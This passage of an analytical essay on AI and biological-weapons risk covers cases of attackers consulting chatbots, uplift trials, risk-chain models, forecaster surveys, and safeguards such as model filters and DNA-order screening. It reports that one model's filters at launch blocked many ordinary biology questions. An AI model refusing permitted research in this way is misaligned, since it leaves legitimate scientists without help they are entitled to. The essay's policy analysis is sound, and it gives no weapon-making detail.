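There is less evidence about people who intended, or allegedly intended, to hurt others. In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in Gujarat, India, arrested three men, one of them a doctor, over an alleged plot to poison people with ricin. The police linked them to the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. Alexe (2026) reports in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that the doctor had not managed to isolate the toxin when the police arrested him.

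She also reports that he had used search engines and at least one public chatbot to look for materials and suppliers, a claim that comes from an assessment by a private firm, Indago. The copy published as WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) includes a note advising readers to verify critical details independently. Even if the claim is correct, we don't know what the chatbot answered or whether it helped him. ThePrint notes that poisons such as ricin are common in the group's own literature, so the doctor had other sources. None of the more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, nearly all from before chatbots, caused mass casualties, according to an Indian defence institute that Alexe cites.

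The case is still informative about partial training. The suspect had a medical degree, a makeshift laboratory, alleged direction from a terrorist group and possibly help from a chatbot, but he had not produced the toxin by the time of the arrests. He might have succeeded later.

Investigators have better evidence of chatbot use in two American attacks with conventional explosives. After a US Army Special Forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information and warnings. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said records from an AI chat application showed that he had researched how to make powerful explosions. Federal prosecutors also accused another man of supplying him with large amounts of material for explosives.

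In both cases, investigators established that the attacker consulted a chatbot but not that he needed it. One had years of military training, and the other allegedly had a supplier. Explosives are also easier than biological weapons to learn about from written instructions, so the cases are weak evidence about biological misuse.

### Amplifying expertise or widening the pool

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London who worked with Marris on the study of synthetic biologists, holds that AI amplifies existing expertise. In the strong form of this view, a model multiplies what a person can already do, so someone with almost no skill can still do almost nothing with its help. The beginners who scored zero in Reflection's trial fit this view.

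Others expect AI to increase the number of people capable of a biological attack. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large one. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Their answers are informed opinion, and they had no more laboratory evidence on trained users than anyone else.

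The two views overlap more than they seem to, because a model that amplifies the skill of a biology graduate who was just short of being able to do something dangerous also adds one person to the pool of people who can. People who lack very little join the pool first, and the disagreement is over how little skill someone can start with and still join it. In the written tests, people with degrees in English or film beat virologists with AI help, which suggests that a model can make up for a large lack of knowledge. The laboratory trials have not yet shown the same for practical work.

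Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in worrying ways (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). But he doesn't think the tools can invent entirely new viruses, or let anyone make a virus without access to the biological supply chain. He considers specialised design programs, not chatbots, to be the pivotal tools.

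His best evidence concerns the ordinary task of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. If each design is an independent try, a team that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have needed to test about 3,000 designs at the earlier rate and only 5 at the later one. A small team can now do a project that once required a large laboratory. It still has to make and test its five designs, so the change matters most to people who already know how to do that.

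## How uplift results feed forecasts of misuse

An uplift study measures how much AI helps with one or two parts of a project, such as writing a plan or growing cells. To estimate the risk of an attack, forecasters also have to judge how many people would try, what else would have to go right and how bad the result would be. They know much less about these factors than about what the study measured.

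### A chain of stages

The usual method is to break an attack into stages and estimate what share of people would get through each one. The expected number of successful attacks in a given period is then

*E* = *N* × *q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₖ*

where *N* is the number of people who would try, and each *q* is the share who pass a stage among those who passed all the earlier ones. If *E* is well below 1, it is roughly the probability of at least one attack.

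Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to compare many weak actors with a few powerful ones. They assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, and that the chance of passing a step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors, then climbing steeply and levelling off. In their model, a powerful actor is more likely to be behind an attack that takes many steps, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source when an attack takes only a few.

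As an invented example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If all of them try a five-step project, the expected number of successes is 0.1 among the weak actors and 5.9 among the strong ones. With only two steps, the expected numbers are 100 and 8.1. An AI model that makes a step nearly certain for everyone has the same effect as removing that step.

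According to *Who Should We Fear More*, when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits an actor most. This matters for AI because a model may help a great deal with a step that was never the main obstacle.

Suppose that 200 people would try over a decade. Of these, 10% would produce a sound plan, 10% of those would manage the laboratory work, and 5% of those would complete everything else. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1. Suppose AI then raises the share with a sound plan from 10% to 50%. The table shows how this expected number changes under different assumptions about the other factors.

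| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The 80 people who gain a sound plan manage the laboratory work only 1% of the time | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Only 1 in 10,000 can complete the last stage | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 5 |
| AI also doubles the number who try | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| AI also saves enough time for three independent attempts at the laboratory work | 0.1 | 1.36 | 13.6 |

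The second row is probably more accurate than the first, at least for beginners. People who could already write a sound plan tend to be better at the other stages too, and in Active Site's laboratory trial the same few people succeeded at several tasks. Multiplying average success rates leaves out this correlation, so it overstates the effect of better plans alone.

In the third row, a fixed bottleneck keeps the total very small, although the ratio is still five. Even if AI made both the plan and the laboratory work certain to succeed, the expected number of successes would be only 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02.

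No uplift trial measures the effects in the last two rows of the table. People might try because AI makes success look possible, whether or not it is. They might also try more often, although three attempts would raise the chance of success much less than the table indicates if the same hidden fault spoils all of them.

### From a trial result to an annual risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, gives estimates for a chain like this. It covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves out states, and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

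Righetti supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. It enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The table gives the main estimates before and after such a system. The last row is the product of the three above it.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
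|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make such a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million of those able | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts a year by people able to do it | 0.009 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.13 | 0.002 → 0.04 |

Before the change, PhDs account for just over half of these attempts. Afterwards, they account for about a tenth, and STEM graduates for about 70%. So most of the added risk comes from people who have some scientific education but couldn't have done the work before. That result depends heavily on the 10-point assumption, and also on the guess that graduates become twice as likely to try once AI can help them.

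Righetti then accounts for people whom the authorities would stop and assumes a 20% chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic. The estimated annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This somewhat supports the individual guesses, but the reviewers used the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that it has the right stages. Righetti also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions using similar models.

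The models available in summer 2025 probably did not meet the first condition, because Active Site's trial makes a 10-point rise in finishers unlikely, even for a virus simpler to make than influenza.

### What 77 forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

Before the results of that trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of beginners who would finish all three core tasks.

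| | With the web only | With models too |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how many beginners would succeed with the web alone, not how much AI would help. Their two medians differ by 10 points, not much more than the superforecasters' 8, and imply the smallest relative gain of any row of forecasts. Experienced virologists may have forgotten how long it took them to learn to handle cells.

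The ranking could be partly luck, because the sample included only 17 virologists. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, though the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of their resampled data sets. The forecasts also covered only one trial, so they are weak evidence that superforecasters understand laboratory work better in general.

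The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from a laboratory accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had best predicted the results of the trial of beginners in a laboratory gave an only slightly lower median of 0.18%.

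Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although most of the 65 had expected the models to help more than the trial found, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Not lowering an estimate was reasonable for people who thought most of the risk in 2028 would come from elsewhere, or from better models.

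The forecasters' answers about future risk were also much closer together the second time. Parry and colleagues describe this as a growing consensus. That may partly explain it, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates, and people move towards a group's opinion even when the group has learned nothing new.

### Why the forecast risk rises less than skill

The survey also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of beginners with models finished the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did while the web-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half did. Raising the completion rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, slightly more than doubled the forecast risk.

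Difficult later stages don't explain this by themselves. In a simple chain, a fivefold rise at one stage multiplies the total by five, however hard the other stages are. The likeliest explanation is that the forecast included outbreaks that don't depend on beginners at all, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by experts or states. A straight line fits the three medians quite well:

risk (%) = 0.2 + 0.02 × *s*

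where *s* is the percentage of beginners with models who finish. The line gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Read this way, 0.2 points of the risk has nothing to do with beginners, and the remaining 0.1 does rise fivefold, to 0.5.

This is only one reading, since Parry and colleagues don't split the forecasts this way and medians don't have to follow a formula. The forecasters may also have thought that most of the extra beginners who passed the laboratory stage would fail later, as in the second row of the invented example. They did see the trial's tasks as more closely connected to making a real virus than to an outbreak.

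All of these percentages are judgments that nobody can check against a measured frequency. The chance of getting through 2028 without such an outbreak would be 99.8% if the true risk were 0.2% and 99.3% if it were 0.7%, so a year without one would be almost no evidence of which forecast was better. The surveys are more useful for showing how much informed people think a given trial result should change the estimated risk.

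Older forecasts of biological risk varied with who made them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament generally predicted lower catastrophic risks from biology than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, at 1% compared with 0.85%. The two groups disagreed more about risks caused by people than about natural ones.

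### Too slow on tests, too fast in the laboratory

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the survey, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change if AI reached various capabilities. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

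Most survey participants thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a written test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. These experts underestimated how soon models would do well on the test, while a different, later group overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Together, the errors are evidence against the idea that experts are simply too worried or too relaxed about AI. Experts expected test scores and practical results to improve together, but so far the scores have improved much faster.

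The answers are also hard to reconcile. The same experts gave a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than their figure for a high score on a written test. The ability to make the virus is surely more alarming. The medians are imprecise, and the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of other abilities to come, but the difference suggests that people don't judge risks of this size consistently.

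The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The earlier group put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on the test. Models had done so by the later survey, so if that forecast was right, the later group's starting estimate should have been near 1.5%. Its median was again 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed a little, and some forecasters may have counted on new safeguards. Even so, forecasts of how risky an AI capability would be seem to be a poor guide to what people will believe once AI has it. This complicates any policy that relies on such forecasts to decide in advance when to act.

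### Results that date quickly

A trial that finds a large benefit for beginners stays informative for longer than one that finds little or none, because later models will probably help at least as much unless developers restrict them. A finding of little or no benefit applies only to the models tested.

The laboratory work in Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the reanalysis followed in November 2026. A government that wanted to understand the trial fully before acting would have waited those 15 months, and would then have learned that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the beginners back.

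Opinion can change faster than this even without a trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review from December 2024, cited one of OpenAI's own exercises. But by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*.

The 77 forecasters didn't expect the laboratory results to change nearly as quickly. After seeing the 2025 figures, their median prediction was that 7% of beginners with models would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those medians look low in light of the reanalysis, because they imply that five years of AI progress will add only a few successes per hundred people. But a single repeat would hardly settle whether they are too low. If the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 beginners could easily produce anything from 1 to 10 finishers, and a true rate of 11% would give 8 or 9 on average.

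Researchers could keep the questions that beginners asked in an old trial and put them to each new model. Specialists could then see within days whether the answers had improved. This would show when a null result has gone out of date, though it can't replace a trial.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Companies had to decide on safeguards before any of these laboratory results existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Later that year, OpenAI began treating some of its models as "High" in biology. The two levels describe much the same degree of help to novices, as *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explains. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that their models provided such help.

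The argument for adding safeguards before a trial gives a clear result is that leaving out needed safeguards would probably do far more harm than adding unneeded ones. Righetti estimates that crossing the threshold without safeguards would cause 12,000 expected deaths a year, a harm worth about $100 billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed it, and that safeguards would remove 50% of the added risk. They would then prevent 600 expected deaths a year, worth about $5 billion, which is probably far more than the filters cost to run. Both percentages are invented, and Righetti's range is so wide that the true benefit could be a small fraction of this or many times larger. But waiting for more certainty has its own risk, because a clear trial result may come only after millions of people have used the model.

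Critics reply that the thresholds go further than the evidence supports. Righetti acknowledges that some experts regard the whole discussion as speculative, and no published laboratory trial has found a statistically significant increase in the number of beginners who finish. Anthropic said it could not rule out meaningful help from Opus 4, but planning trials as small as its own can never rule out a 10-point improvement. If a company applies the "cannot rule out" test with such small groups, the outcome depends as much on the size of the trial as on the model.

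Filters also burden legitimate research. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%. That large a reduction suggests the first version was much stricter than it needed to be. Filters block many innocent people because hardly anyone who asks about biology means harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask and ten of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 9 or 10 attackers and 20,000 innocent people, or 3,000 innocent people if mistaken blocks are cut by 85%.

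The precautionary case seems stronger, but only for safeguards that a company can later loosen. Mistaken blocks delay researchers, but a company can correct them within months, as Anthropic did. The critics are right that companies should state what evidence would lead them to lift a restriction. Groups of about 30 people would be enough to make "we can rule it out" a possible answer.

### What happens to safeguards as people need less skill

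For most of the history of biological weapons, scarce expertise has been a safeguard. If AI supplies more of it, we have to rely more on other protections. In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures, aimed at events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that no single measure is bulletproof, so the aim is to make every stage harder. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the measures as restricting access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, monitoring for signs of misuse and deterring people from trying.

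Layered safeguards work well when they fail independently. If three safeguards each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets past them all. But Guerra lists three main ways AI adds to the danger: helping people acquire weapons, design new ones, and bypass biosecurity controls. If the same model weakens several safeguards at once, more than one attempt in eight will get through.

Controls on models become more valuable as models supply more of the expertise, because a person who can't use the model then loses more. An attacker lost little when a 2023 chatbot refused to help. But controls become much less valuable once anyone can download a similar model. Filters for alarming questions suit beginners, but controls on skilled users need to depend more on who is asking. Anthropic began to give vetted life scientists wider access in September 2026. Guerra proposes tiered access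 for legitimate scientists to the biological data that would be most useful for misuse. Owens points out that such restrictions could slow research, since much of this data is now open to everyone.

*Screening of DNA orders* probably gains the most. A project that needs synthetic DNA still needs it even if software does all the planning, and a supplier can check the order and the customer without knowing how skilled the customer is. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires such screening in federally funded life science. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how the policy works. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those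 suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and report suspicious orders. New machines must block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

NTI mainly criticizes the policy for not covering private laboratories, companies or individuals, though suppliers may choose to screen everyone. The rules most directly reach trained scientists with grants and an institution, while the companies' thresholds concern novices, who seldom have either. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

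Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which experts considered a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. They expected the risk to fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies protected their models against manipulation and the law required suppliers to screen customers and orders. That would remove nearly 90% of the risk added by AI. The estimate assumes that all major economies have such laws, so the American policy can deliver only part of the benefit. Support for going further is unusually broad. Life scientists, technologists, former White House officials and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both chambers of Congress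 would cover private buyers too.

Oversight of laboratories prevents less misuse if people can do dangerous work without joining one. It remains important for insiders and trained scientists, who may benefit from AI sooner than beginners do. A US policy from July 2026 prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that could make a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy replaces rules based mainly on lists of pathogens with a judgment of each project's risk. That suits AI-assisted research better, because a new design may not be on any list, but it gives institutions much more to review. If automated laboratories took over more of the bench work, overseeing them would become more valuable,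 because the companies that run them could check what customers asked them to make.

*Detection and preparedness* work just as well when attackers need less expertise, because an outbreak looks the same to a hospital whoever started it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends better monitoring for outbreaks and better tracing of their source. In RAND's strategy, preparedness is also a form of deterrence, because an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics. Unlike the other safeguards, these are worth having even if the forecasts of AI misuse are far too high.

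### Deciding in advance what would count

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues for deciding before an emergency which observable events should trigger which actions. For example, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia in 2023, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people, and local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

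He proposes three triggers for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgment. Another is an order to a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory for a worrying AI-generated sequence. The last is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He combines these triggers with independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

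These are better triggers than a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question, because each concerns what people can do with the answer. But governments would need most of the actions in place before a trigger occurs. Independent testing, for instance, is how anyone would find out that the first trigger had occurred, so it can't be the response to it. The word "substantially" is also as open to argument as the companies' thresholds.

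Trial results could make the first and last triggers more exact. A government might decide now to introduce mandatory screening for private buyers if the share of beginners who finish Active Site's core tasks rises by 15 points. A rise from 5% to 20% would double the median outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.6%, according to the straight line fitted to the forecasters' answers. A trial large enough to detect that rise would report too late to cover the newest models, so it would make sense to add an earlier trigger that needs no laboratory. For example, the trigger could be a new model giving workable answers to most of the badly worded questions that 2025 models failed to answer workably. That result would justify starting the next trial and tightening access until the trial finished.
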